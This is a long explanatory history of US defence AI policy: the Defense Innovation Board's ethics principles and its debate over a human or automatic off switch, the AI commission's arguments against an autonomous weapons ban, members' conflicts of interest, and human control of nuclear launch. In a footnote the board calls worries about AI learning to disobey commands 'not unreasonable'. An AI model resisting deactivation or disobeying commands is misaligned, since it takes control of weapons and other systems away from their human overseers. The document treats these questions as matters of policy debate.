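Schmidt gave the job to the board's science and technology subcommittee. In August 2018 the Pentagon formed an informal working group of officials from partner countries and about 25 of its own organisations, including the services' lawyers. In October the board approved a nine-month plan of public meetings and expert roundtables. Inside Defense noted that employees at several technology companies were still refusing to work on military AI at the time.

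The closed roundtables took place in 2019 at Harvard in January, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. Each was supposed to be accompanied by a public session, but the public session at Harvard was not held because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice of such meetings. The board also ran a classified session in which participants attacked the draft principles, and an exercise that applied them to realistic scenarios. By the end it had heard from more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments.

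The board brought in Heather Roff, a scholar of AI ethics, who wrote the text with the subcommittee's members. They first surveyed the AI principles that other organisations had published. They chose the word "traceable", for example, to match principles that the United States and 42 other countries had approved in May 2019 at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

Before the vote, more than 20 serving generals, admirals and senior civilian officials scrutinized the draft. The Defense Innovation Board wrote in the supporting document to its *AI Principles* that these leaders had pointed out operational problems the principles might make worse, and that it had refined its recommendations as a result. It did not publish the earlier wording, so it is unclear what changes they prompted.

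### The vote and the off switch

The board met at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019, with 12 voting members, five of them by phone. One of the five, the engineering professor Missy Cummings, had been a Navy fighter pilot but not a flag officer. The members spent most of their discussion of the principles on what the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) call the "off switch question".

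Hillis started the debate by asking for an explicit rule that a human could reliably deactivate any of the Pentagon's AI systems, which he said could behave in ways their designers found very hard to predict. Schmidt proposed a compromise under which either a human or an automatic mechanism could do it. The members accepted his wording and passed the principles unanimously. Michael McQuade, who had led the discussion, told reporters afterwards that it was "probably not as relevant" whether a machine or a person deactivated a system, according to Defense Daily (2019).

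The choice between a human and an automatic cut-off matters a good deal if the fault is in the software that is supposed to detect faults. If a drone mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher and its self-check finds nothing wrong, an automatic cut-off won't trigger, and only a person watching from outside could stop the attack. The case for Schmidt's wording is that a human off switch needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam or possibly hijack. A drone that shuts itself down when it strays outside its assigned area is then safer than one that waits for an order.

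In a footnote the board gave another reason for not requiring a complete off switch. The military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and the board thought a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". That argument is fair for a missile in its last few seconds of flight, but much weaker for a system that runs for days or keeps learning after it enters service. The board conceded in the same footnote that worries about AI learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable".

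### What the Pentagon changed

Mark Esper, who had succeeded Mattis, adopted the principles on February 24, 2020. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, credited the board's recommendations. Officials kept the names of all five principles but rewrote every definition.

| Principle | The board, October 2019 | The Pentagon, February 2020 |
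|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Personnel use appropriate levels of "judgment and care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
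| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that are transparent and auditable | The same, for "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, with testing for safety, security and robustness over the system's whole life | Well-defined uses, with testing for safety, security and effectiveness over the system's whole life |
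| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a human or an automatic mechanism can disengage or deactivate it | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, with "the ability to disengage or deactivate" it |

The Pentagon made the board's text firmer by changing "should" to "will", but most of its other changes loosened the wording.

The biggest loss in the Pentagon's version is probably the word "outcomes". The board's version kept people responsible for what an AI system ends up doing, while the Pentagon's covers only developing, deploying and using it, which people may do carefully even when the result is terrible. Pentagon lawyers had a decent reason to prefer this, since the law of war judges commanders on the information they had at the time, as the board itself had explained. But in AI accidents, it is likely that each person will have acted reasonably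 and the system will still have attacked the wrong target.

Hillis asked for a human off switch, and the board settled for a human or automatic one. The Pentagon's sentence on deactivation mentions neither humans nor automatic mechanisms. Read literally, it gives the ability to deactivate to the AI capabilities themselves. The wording allows a human off switch, but a supplier could comply without one.

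Officials also dropped the board's reference to "escalatory" behaviour. The board had in mind a military version of a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse within minutes. Two sides' AI systems might similarly provoke each other before any human had decided to fight. The Pentagon's phrase "unintended behavior" covers this case but does not mention escalation.

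The first principle borrows from the human judgment standard for weapons in Directive 3000.09. It extends that idea to all military AI, including software for logistics or personnel, and is similarly vague.

### How much came from retired officers

The Pentagon kept the Defense Innovation Board's five headings and many of its phrases, and named the board as the source. A political declaration on military AI, which the State Department launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed, repeats the Pentagon's language about disengaging or deactivating systems that show unintended behaviour.

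A philosopher of technology, the board's civilian staff, and members from companies and universities wrote the principles. Retired officers appear only on the list of people the board consulted. General John Allen, a retired Marine who had commanded allied forces in Afghanistan, attended a roundtable while he was president of the Brookings Institution. Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general who ran a software institute at Carnegie Mellon, also attended one. The board said its participants included "retired four-star generals", but Allen is the only one on the published list. Others may be among the handful of participants who asked the board to withhold their names.

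About as many former civilian officials took part. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, attended a roundtable, and the board interviewed Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Christine Fox, a former acting deputy secretary. The list also includes a campaigner from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. The board noted that the people listed did not necessarily endorse the result.

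Allen or Work may have said something in a closed meeting that changed a line of the draft, but there is no public record of it. There is stronger evidence that the serving officers who cross-examined the draft influenced it, because the board acknowledged that they did. Serving officers ordinarily have this advantage over retired ones because they know what the department is currently building, and the department will have to work under the rules.

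### Roma Laster's complaint

Technology executives had far more influence on the board than retired officers, and a staff member had already tried to limit the executives' access. Roma Laster, a former Marine, was the board's designated federal officer, responsible for making sure members followed ethics rules. In August 2017 she warned that Mattis was about to swear in Jeff Bezos, the head of Amazon, as a member although Bezos had never completed the background check for a security clearance. The Pentagon cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand.

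Laster's dispute with Schmidt concerned travel. Bandler and colleagues reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Mattis let Schmidt and the board go anywhere in the department and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programmes. Three members then had direct or indirect ties to Google and two to United Technologies, so Laster asked how to apply the permission without giving those companies an unfair advantage. According to the grievance she later filed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, and her boss told her never to speak to Schmidt again, because he was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". She also wrote a memo about a briefing at which Schmidt heard that Amazon supplied a project's cloud service and asked whether the officials had considered other providers, one of which was Google.

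The Pentagon removed Laster from the board's staff in November 2017 and denied her grievance. A former official said she was removed because "she insisted on them following the rules". A Silicon Valley supporter of the board saw the episode as a bureaucracy using rules to slow progress.

Schmidt himself did not reply. The Pentagon denied that Mattis had widened Schmidt's privileges, calling them "no more and no less" than under Carter. Dana White, Mattis's former press secretary, said on his behalf that all members needed full access to do their job and that Mattis had insisted on it. Neither statement addresses Laster's main worry, whether people with ties to a supplier should have that access at all.

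All this happened before the AI project began, and Laster made no allegation about the principles. But the principles do raise a similar question. Companies that wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon stood to gain from principles that reassured their engineers without preventing many sales, and the board wrote that it did not intend to "restrict the Department's capabilities". Conflict-of-interest law seldom covers such broad policy and probably would not have applied. Still, it's hard to find a line in the text that looks like a favour to Google. Hillis, the member who pushed hardest for the strictest clause, was also a technology executive.

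Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, on December 13, 2022, asking for information about reports that Schmidt had used this board and a later AI commission to further his own financial interests (Senator Warren's office, 2022).

### Two purges and a merger

Austin, a retired Army general, had already emptied the boards once, in January 2021. Soon after taking office, he ordered a review of all the Pentagon's advisory committees and ended the service of hundreds of members, including those on the Defense Innovation Board. Trump had put several political allies on the boards in his last weeks in office, and removing everyone was a way to remove them without singling them out.

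When the board returned in 2022, it had more former leaders than when it wrote the principles. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, became chair. The new members included Michael Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Gordon, a former deputy to the director of national intelligence. Gordon also sat on the boards of two government contractors, CACI and BlackSky, according to GovConWire.

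Pete Hegseth repeated Austin's purge in 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), dated April 23, he dismissed the members of every committee under review, saying the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". He let his deputy keep anyone needed for national security. For the review, officials had been asked to explain on a single page how each committee's advice fitted the president's goals. *Advisers Purged at Pentagon* (Caldwell, 2025) reported that those dismissed from the separate Defense Policy Board included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense.

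On January 29, 2026, Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War has since named 33 members. Eight are retired from the military, but none was a general or admiral. Two held senior civilian posts in Trump's first term, Christopher Miller as acting secretary of defense and David Norquist as deputy secretary. The board's first tasks concern a missile test site in the Pacific and the Pentagon's software delivery.

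The new board has worked less openly so far. Its three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026 was closed to the public. The old board held some closed meetings too, but it debated and voted on the AI principles in front of an audience and on a livestream, so people can look up who argued for a guaranteed human off switch, which the Pentagon's AI lacks.

### Whether the principles still bind anyone

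The principles are policy, not law. A defence secretary adopted them and a later one can drop them, and nobody outside the Pentagon can sue over a breach. In 2019, the Brookings commentary *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* called the board's recommendations non-binding but predicted that the Pentagon would carry out many of them.

The Pentagon followed up on the principles for a few years. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was spreading AI through the services, coordinated the work. The Pentagon reaffirmed the principles in 2021 and published a plan for implementing them in 2022. The board had asked for this sort of follow-up in its 12 recommendations, which included a senior steering committee and a way of ranking AI uses by risk.

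The Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). On Trump's orders, the Pentagon's main AI office has changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that experts wanted the office to publish more about its work, as it used to.

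The principles have the most force in weapons policy. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with them, so the senior officials who review a new autonomous weapon have a reason to ask whether anyone can shut it down. The requirement holds until the Pentagon issues the new directive that Trump ordered in June 2026. Hegseth's January memo on AI favored speed over caution, so the drafters may not be keen to keep the requirement.

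## The National Security Commission on AI and its case against a ban

The Defense Innovation Board wrote principles for using AI but took no position on a treaty against autonomous weapons. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, told Congress that the United States should stay out of any global ban. Its vice chair was Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel who had been deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. He argued against a ban more bluntly in public than the commission did in print.

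### Who sat on the commission

Congress created the commission in the defence policy act that President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce chose one. According to the commission's list, Mac Thornberry, then the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt, and Jack Reed, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated Work. Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, chose William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business.

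Work seems to have been the only member with a career in uniform. Nobody on the commission had been a general, an admiral, a defense secretary or the head of a spy agency. Katharina McFarland had been an assistant secretary of defense for acquisition, and Jason Matheny an assistant director of national intelligence. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests on behalf of the CIA, and Gilman Louie had founded it. Including Work, five members had a background in defense or intelligence. Another five came from big technology companies: Schmidt, Moore, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business.

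Work had a stake in the subject. He set up Project Maven as deputy secretary of defense, and soon after leaving the Pentagon in 2017 he joined the board of Raytheon, which makes missiles.

In its interim report of November 2019, the commission urged the military to adopt AI without letting debates over ethics and human control "paralyze AI development", according to Breaking Defense (2019).

### Whether autonomous weapons can obey the law of war

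The commission set out its position most fully in chapter 4 of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners began with the law, writing that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons "have been and can continue to be used" lawfully if a human authorises their use.

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. It also forbids attacks likely to kill an excessive number of civilians relative to the military gain, a rule called proportionality. The commissioners expected target-recognition software to make fewer mistakes than people do in telling combatants from civilians. They cited research that traced about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. They left the moral judgment about proportionality to a human commander and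 said engineers should design weapons to carry out the commander's directions.

The commissioners also argued that someone would still be responsible for what a machine did. Once a person authorises an attack on a target or a group of targets, the later steps can run automatically and that person remains accountable. A weapon that operates for a long time in a city needs fresh approval more often than one working underwater or in space. The commissioners rejected a rule that a human must approve every step, because commanders might then turn to less precise, unguided weapons and kill more civilians.

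The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, replied in Just Security later that month. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly whom, when or where it will strike. The ICRC argued that this unpredictability undermines the judgments in context that the law calls for people to make. Weapons that learn what to attack are less predictable still, because even their developers may be unable to say how the software will behave. The ICRC added that the commission had examined unpredictability mainly as a cause of escalation and could have said more about the danger to civilians.

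The commission's claim depends largely on the words "properly designed and tested". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles can meet that condition. ICRC (2026) accepts that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. So the commissioners were right about the past, but we can infer little from that record about a drone that seeks out and attacks trucks in a town.

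Both sides agreed that AI weapons need tighter control in towns. The commissioners would have left the details to designers and commanders, with human checkpoints "when feasible and deemed necessary". The ICRC wanted strict limits on the kinds of weapon and where armies use them, and a requirement that people be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off. The ICRC has the stronger argument, because a limit that armies can waive as unfeasible mostly restrains those that were already careful.

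### Confidence in the Pentagon, suspicion of its rivals

The commissioners next argued that the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough. They pointed to the two rounds of senior approval in Directive 3000.09, legal reviews of new weapons, and the military lawyers who advise commanders in the field. They also wrote that the ICRC had "lauded the strength and transparency" of the American system. But in the passage they quoted, from a 2006 guide, the ICRC only listed the United States among eight countries that had legal reviews and had shared the rules for them.

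The commission's case against a ban depends on the Pentagon continuing to behave as it did in 2021. The procedures the commissioners praised are mostly policy rather than law, and in 2026 Trump ordered a new version of the directive while Pete Hegseth set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Critics could fairly say that a treaty would have been harder to discard, though countries can also leave treaties, as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did with the Mine Ban Treaty.

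The commissioners trusted Russia and China much less. Neither country had published anything like Directive 3000.09. Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, and China was exporting armed drones, including a helicopter drone called the Blowfish A3 whose maker advertised autonomous lethal strikes. Russia's conduct in Syria is evidence of actual recklessness, but the evidence about China is thinner, consisting largely of the lack of a published policy and a manufacturer's advertising. The commissioners acknowledged that procedures might exist in secret.

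Suspicion of rivals can also be a reason to agree on limits. If Russia and China interpret the law of war more loosely than the United States does, there is more reason to write down a common interpretation. The commissioners partly accepted this when they asked the United States to develop "international standards of practice" with its allies. The ICRC took up the point in its reply, arguing that agreed limits would give states confidence in each other's interpretation of the law, which national policies alone could not do.

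### The objections to a treaty

The commissioners opposed a global treaty for reasons of definition, verification, compliance and alliance politics, and these objections differ a good deal in strength.

The commissioners wrote that states had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. That was true in 2021, but by December 2025 the expert group in Geneva had a provisional description close to the Pentagon's own. The commissioners also doubted that anyone could write a clear, enforceable definition without restricting weapons the United States already had, such as automatic missile defences.

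Work had put this more angrily at a conference in August 2019. Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'* (2019) reported his complaint that campaigners were trying to ban an unsupervised, self-targeting weapon that did not exist. He also said their proposal was so broad that it would outlaw software that helps analysts and pilots find targets, and that people would die as a result. These complaints can hardly both be true of the same text, since a ban limited to weapons that nobody has would take nothing away from soldiers today. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, answered that the campaign wanted a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and that it was deliberately acting before fully autonomous weapons existed.

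The commissioners rejected a prohibition of "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems", a much wider ban than their most careful critics wanted. Two months later, ICRC (2021) recommended banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricting the rest. A government could follow that recommendation and still keep its missile defences.

The commission's best objection to a ban is that compliance would be hard to verify. Two drones can look identical and differ only in a software setting, so an inspector would have to read a weapon's code at short notice, which few governments would allow. Richard Perle raised a similar objection to nuclear disarmament in 1997, but software is harder to verify than warheads, which are physical objects.

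Supporters of a treaty can reply that states sometimes obey rules even without inspections. States seem to have largely kept to the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which has no inspections. But such lasers were never very useful, unlike autonomous weapons. The commissioners also recommended a pledge that only humans would authorise nuclear launches, even though they admitted that nobody could verify it. This is less inconsistent with opposing a ban than it sounds, because a state gives up little by keeping the nuclear pledge while its rival cheats, but may lose a war by scrapping its autonomous drones while its rival keeps them.

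The commissioners asked the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways of checking compliance with future agreements. A weapon might, for example, keep tamper-proof records of what it did, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a breach. The commissioners left open "the future possibility of regulating specific types" of weapon if an agreement could be verified.

The commission predicted that promises by Russia and China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain the United States and its allies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who favours a ban, had already warned of a danger that this argument does not address. He told Breaking Defense in 2019 that his main fear was that terrorists or brutal governments could use swarms of cheap drones for mass killing. He said technology developed by national armies would spread to them. If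 small autonomous weapons stayed legal, he did not expect major powers to accept low limits on how many they could own. He said Work should propose treaty language that protected the uses he valued and prevented mass killing.

The Geneva talks of November 2026 are mixed evidence on whether Russia would comply with a treaty. Russia fought to weaken the final text, which it would have had little reason to do if it meant to sign a treaty and ignore it, so Moscow may have thought a treaty would hurt its interests. But a country that refuses to negotiate is unlikely to join, and if Russia stayed out, the treaty would not bind it and the commission's practical conclusion would stand.

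Finally, the commissioners worried that allies might sign a ban without the United States, which would make it harder for US and allied forces to fight together. They noted that no country with a US defence treaty had backed a ban by March 2021. This worry is the weakest of their objections, because most of NATO joined the Mine Ban Treaty without the United States and the alliance kept working.

### Work's "moral imperative"

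Work gave the most quoted defence of the commission's position on January 26, 2021, at the end of a two-day public meeting on the draft report. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, that he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people in battle, and so to reduce casualties and skirmishes caused by misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said.

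The argument is that frightened, tired soldiers with poor information kill the wrong people. Software does not get frightened or tired, and it may recognise a tank or an ambulance more reliably than they do. If so, refusing to find out would mean accepting deaths that armies could have prevented. Work called this a hypothesis, and as a hypothesis it is a good reason to do research.

The hope of reducing misidentification is a weaker reason to oppose a treaty. The Afghanistan figure measures how often people misidentified targets, not whether software would have done better, and the commissioners cited no trial in which an autonomous weapon had outperformed a human crew. Software could also reduce misidentification without choosing the target, by warning a pilot that the vehicle on the screen looks like a school bus. The ICRC said that none of its proposed limits would stop armies from using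 AI to support human decisions.

Average error rates can also be misleading. One soldier may mistake a wedding for a gathering of fighters, but a flaw in recognition software may cause the same mistake in every drone that runs it. A weapon could have a lower error rate than a human crew over a year and still do something terrible on the one day it meets conditions it can't handle. Testing can reduce that risk, though it is hard to test for conditions nobody thought of.

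The ICRC used Work's phrase to support the opposite position, suggesting that there might be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly, because an algorithm has no moral or legal agency and should not determine who dies. Someone who holds this view would reject such weapons even if they made fewer mistakes. Better data could in principle settle the dispute over error rates, but it can't settle this disagreement.

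Work had gone further in 2019, when he called the campaign's position "unethical" and "immoral" because he thought it would sacrifice American troops and civilians to prevent a weapon that might never exist. Russell objected that the campaigners had a reasonable disagreement with Work about the odds of misuse and failure. Work also said that year that there was no evidence the United States would ever use an unsupervised, self-targeting weapon. His reassurance looks weaker now that the Pentagon is organising a command for autonomous warfare, though nobody has said that the command's weapons would work without supervision.

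Russell did agree with Work that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the greatest danger. Work was more afraid of software that advises commanders. He gave the example of a program in a Chinese headquarters predicting that the Americans were about to attack and recommending that China strike first.

### What the commission took from arms control experts

The commissioners were more receptive to outsiders' arguments about accidental escalation than to their arguments for a ban. They warned that AI could speed up fighting until leaders had too little time to calm a crisis, and that untested systems on different sides could interact in unplanned ways.

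In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) traced this part of the report to a meeting on November 24, 2020, between commission representatives and arms control experts. The experts wanted human control of every nuclear decision, automated "tripwires" that would block escalation unless a human approved it, and talks with Russia and China. Klare wrote that the commission included all of these in one form or another. His article appeared in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which had organised the meeting, so he had some interest in finding that it influenced the report. But the evidence supports him, because the commissioners published their draft weeks after the meeting and the final chapter proposes "automated escalation tripwires".

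The chapter also proposed a deal on how autonomous military systems should behave around each other, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. Such a deal would restrict behaviour that both sides can see, so it would avoid much of the verification problem.

### Executives, abstentions and Schmidt's investments

The commissioners approved the 756-page report on March 1, 2021. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Those chapters covered the Pentagon's digital foundations and federal support for AI research, including public funding for cloud computing, which Google and Microsoft sell. VentureBeat did not mention abstentions by Jassy, whose company was the largest seller of cloud computing, or by Catz. At the time, Amazon was suing over the Pentagon's decision to give Microsoft a $10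 billion cloud contract that Oracle had also wanted.

Neither man abstained on the weapons chapter, and it's not clear that either should have. None of the four companies was mainly a weapons maker, and a treaty would still have let them sell the Pentagon cloud services for almost any other purpose. Work's seat on Raytheon's board was more directly related to the subject than any of the executives' jobs.

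The sharpest criticism concerned Schmidt's investments. Senator Warren's office, citing reports by CNBC and the news site Protocol, said in its December 2022 letter that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. Some of these companies won government contracts while he chaired the commission or the Defense Innovation Board. The Air Force selected Rebellion Defense, which Schmidt's venture firm Innovation Endeavors had backed, for contracts with a ceiling of $950 million. Duality Technologies, an encryption company, won a $14.5 million Pentagon research contract while he chaired the AI commission, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

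Estimates of the total vary. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* reports at least 57 AI start-ups backed by funds that Schmidt ran or had a stake in, seven of which won government contracts or support. It is unclear how many of those investments date from his time as chair.

In 2019, the commission's first year of work, Schmidt's private foundation also put $17 million into a China-linked fund, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. That weakens the idea that he exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit, though it doesn't remove the appearance of a conflict of interest.

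Schmidt did disclose at least some of his holdings to the government. Records that the commission released show that he filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, and Warren's letter acknowledged that he had declared a personal investment in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. The public learned of his connection to Beacon only later. Warren asked the Pentagon whether it had given Schmidt or any other member a waiver from ethics rules, and whether anyone had asked members to sell their holdings.

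These conflicts of interest matter much more for the commission's spending advice than for its opposition to a ban. It asked Congress to double federal spending on AI research outside defence each year, to $32 billion by 2026, and Schmidt's companies could expect to benefit from that. It is less clear how they would benefit from the rejection of a treaty. The commission's defenders could add that elected officials had chosen most of the members, that its recommendations were not binding, and that most people who understood AI in 2018 worked for companies with a commercial interest in it.

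### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commission presented itself as unusually open. In the preface to its final report, the commissioners described five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of live-streamed debate, more than 2,500 pages of released records and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. They also wrote that all 15 members, drawn from both parties' lists, had reached consensus.

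Much of that openness came from a court order. The commission's first five full meetings, from March 2019 to January 2020, were closed to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for records and access to meetings, got neither in time, and sued in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the commission was an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. The commission then argued that it could not also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings. McFadden rejected that argument in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (June 1, 2020), describing the first law as looking backward to existing documents and the second as looking forward to future meetings.

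The commission held its first live-streamed meeting seven weeks later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020), Schmidt opened it by praising transparency, and the members unanimously approved all 35 recommendations. If EPIC had lost, Work might have made his remark about a moral imperative in a closed meeting. EPIC and the commission settled their dispute in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

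EPIC had asked the commission to recommend binding limits on AI. It criticised the final report for proposing none and for not supporting a ban on autonomous weapons.

### What Congress adopted

The commission was good at getting its ideas into law. It sent Congress recommendations in instalments, and the commissioners said in their *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) that they had drafted legislation and executive orders to help Congress and the president move quickly. The best count of the results is in the hearing record, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said that the commission's recommendations from early 2020 had produced 13 provisions in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. Most were about recruiting and training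 people who understand AI. He mentioned none about weapons, and the commission had not yet finished its weapons chapter when it made those recommendations.

The final report contained more than 100 recommendations, more than 50 of them under the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction. In 2022 the Senate's version of the next NDAA included $75 million for carrying out the commission's proposals. According to Warren's letter, Schmidt claimed a much larger effect, saying the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion". He also said a separate team had had a similar effect on secret spending, a claim that outsiders cannot check.

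The commissioners addressed the weapons chapter's five recommendations chiefly to the executive branch and asked almost nothing of Congress. The recommendations concerned human control of nuclear launch, talks with Russia and China, standards of practice with allies, research into verification, and research into stopping the spread of these weapons. The State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI may have drawn on the commission's work, since it came later and somewhat resembles the standards the commissioners wanted. But "standards of practice" is too common a phrase to show where the idea came from, and the declaration's language on switching systems off comes from the Pentagon's own principles.

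US policy on a ban would almost certainly have been the same without the commission. The United States already opposed a treaty in 2019, and the commissioners wrote that they supported "the current U.S. policy". Democratic and Republican administrations have kept to it since. At most, the commission made it easier for President Biden, who had been in office for less than six weeks when the report appeared, to leave the policy alone. Democrats had nominated at least five of the members, and Work had served under President Obama, so Biden could not easily have dismissed the report as Republican.

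The commission's reasoning was popular in Congress, though it may not have changed any minds. At the March 2021 hearing, Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that on autonomous weapons Russia and China "do not struggle with the moral restrictions faced by democratic governments." Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on Langevin's subcommittee, said that the Pentagon had to be willing to take risks.

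### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in October 2021, when its legal mandate ran out. Schmidt then spun it off into a non-profit organisation that would continue the same work outside government, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). In his written statement to the Senate, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt called the new organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonpartisan body that makes recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness.

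Schmidt co-founded the project, chairs it and provides most of its money, according to Fortune (2025). It operates as a subsidiary of his family's private foundation. The project also hosts an AI Expo in Washington, where officials and companies meet. The governor of Mississippi gave a keynote there in 2025 and told Fortune he wanted to talk to the people who would decide where to invest.

The change of legal form undid most of what EPIC had won. Because Congress had created the commission and its members worked for the government, at least on paper, they had to disclose their finances to ethics officials and, after June 2020, meet in public. A private non-profit that advises the government on its own initiative has neither duty, and its chairman can recommend that the Pentagon buy more AI without needing a waiver.

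## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch

The commissioners who opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons still wanted governments to promise explicitly that only people would ever authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China have all since put something similar in writing. American officials already held this view before the commission urged it, so it is harder to say what former leaders added.

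### What the commission asked for

In its 2021 final report, NSCAI asked Washington to put this promise in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. The commissioners also wanted American diplomats to press Russia, China and the other nuclear states to make the same promise. They described all this as a way to "cement and highlight" existing policy, and cited a 2020 Pentagon handbook under which only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

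They thought the rule worth repeating because a public promise slightly eases rivals' fears. If Chinese leaders suspect that American software could launch missiles by itself, they have a reason to automate their own forces. The United States then has the same reason, even though both sides would prefer that neither did it.

In a footnote, the commissioners admitted that a promise would not restrain a government that trusts machines more than its own officers to carry out a launch order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead, though by most accounts a duty crew still had to send the order.

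The commissioners' rule covered only the decision to launch. In another footnote, they wrote that AI should help with early warning and with comparing several sensors to rule out false alarms.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua talks

The commissioners also noticed that Chinese experts had been joining Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between former officials and scholars from different countries. They took this as a possible sign that Beijing wanted official talks.

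The best-known of these dialogues began in 2019. Brookings, the Washington think tank, proposed it to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy after a conference session on AI that July. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, chaired the Tsinghua centre. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings and had business ties to the AI industry, led the American side. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's charity, as sponsors.

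The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. They kept the discussions confidential until Fu and Allen (2020) described them in paired essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The teams discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI weapons, how people should oversee the weapons, and whether governments should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. They agreed that AI weapons should obey the law of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Neither essay listed nuclear launch as a point of agreement. Like the commissioners, Fu doubted that the world would agree on a total ban.

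Several participants in the talks explained their methods at a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said the most useful early step was to have each team write a memo on how it thought AI systems fail. A country may cut corners on safety to keep up if it believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers. The memos made that belief harder to hold.

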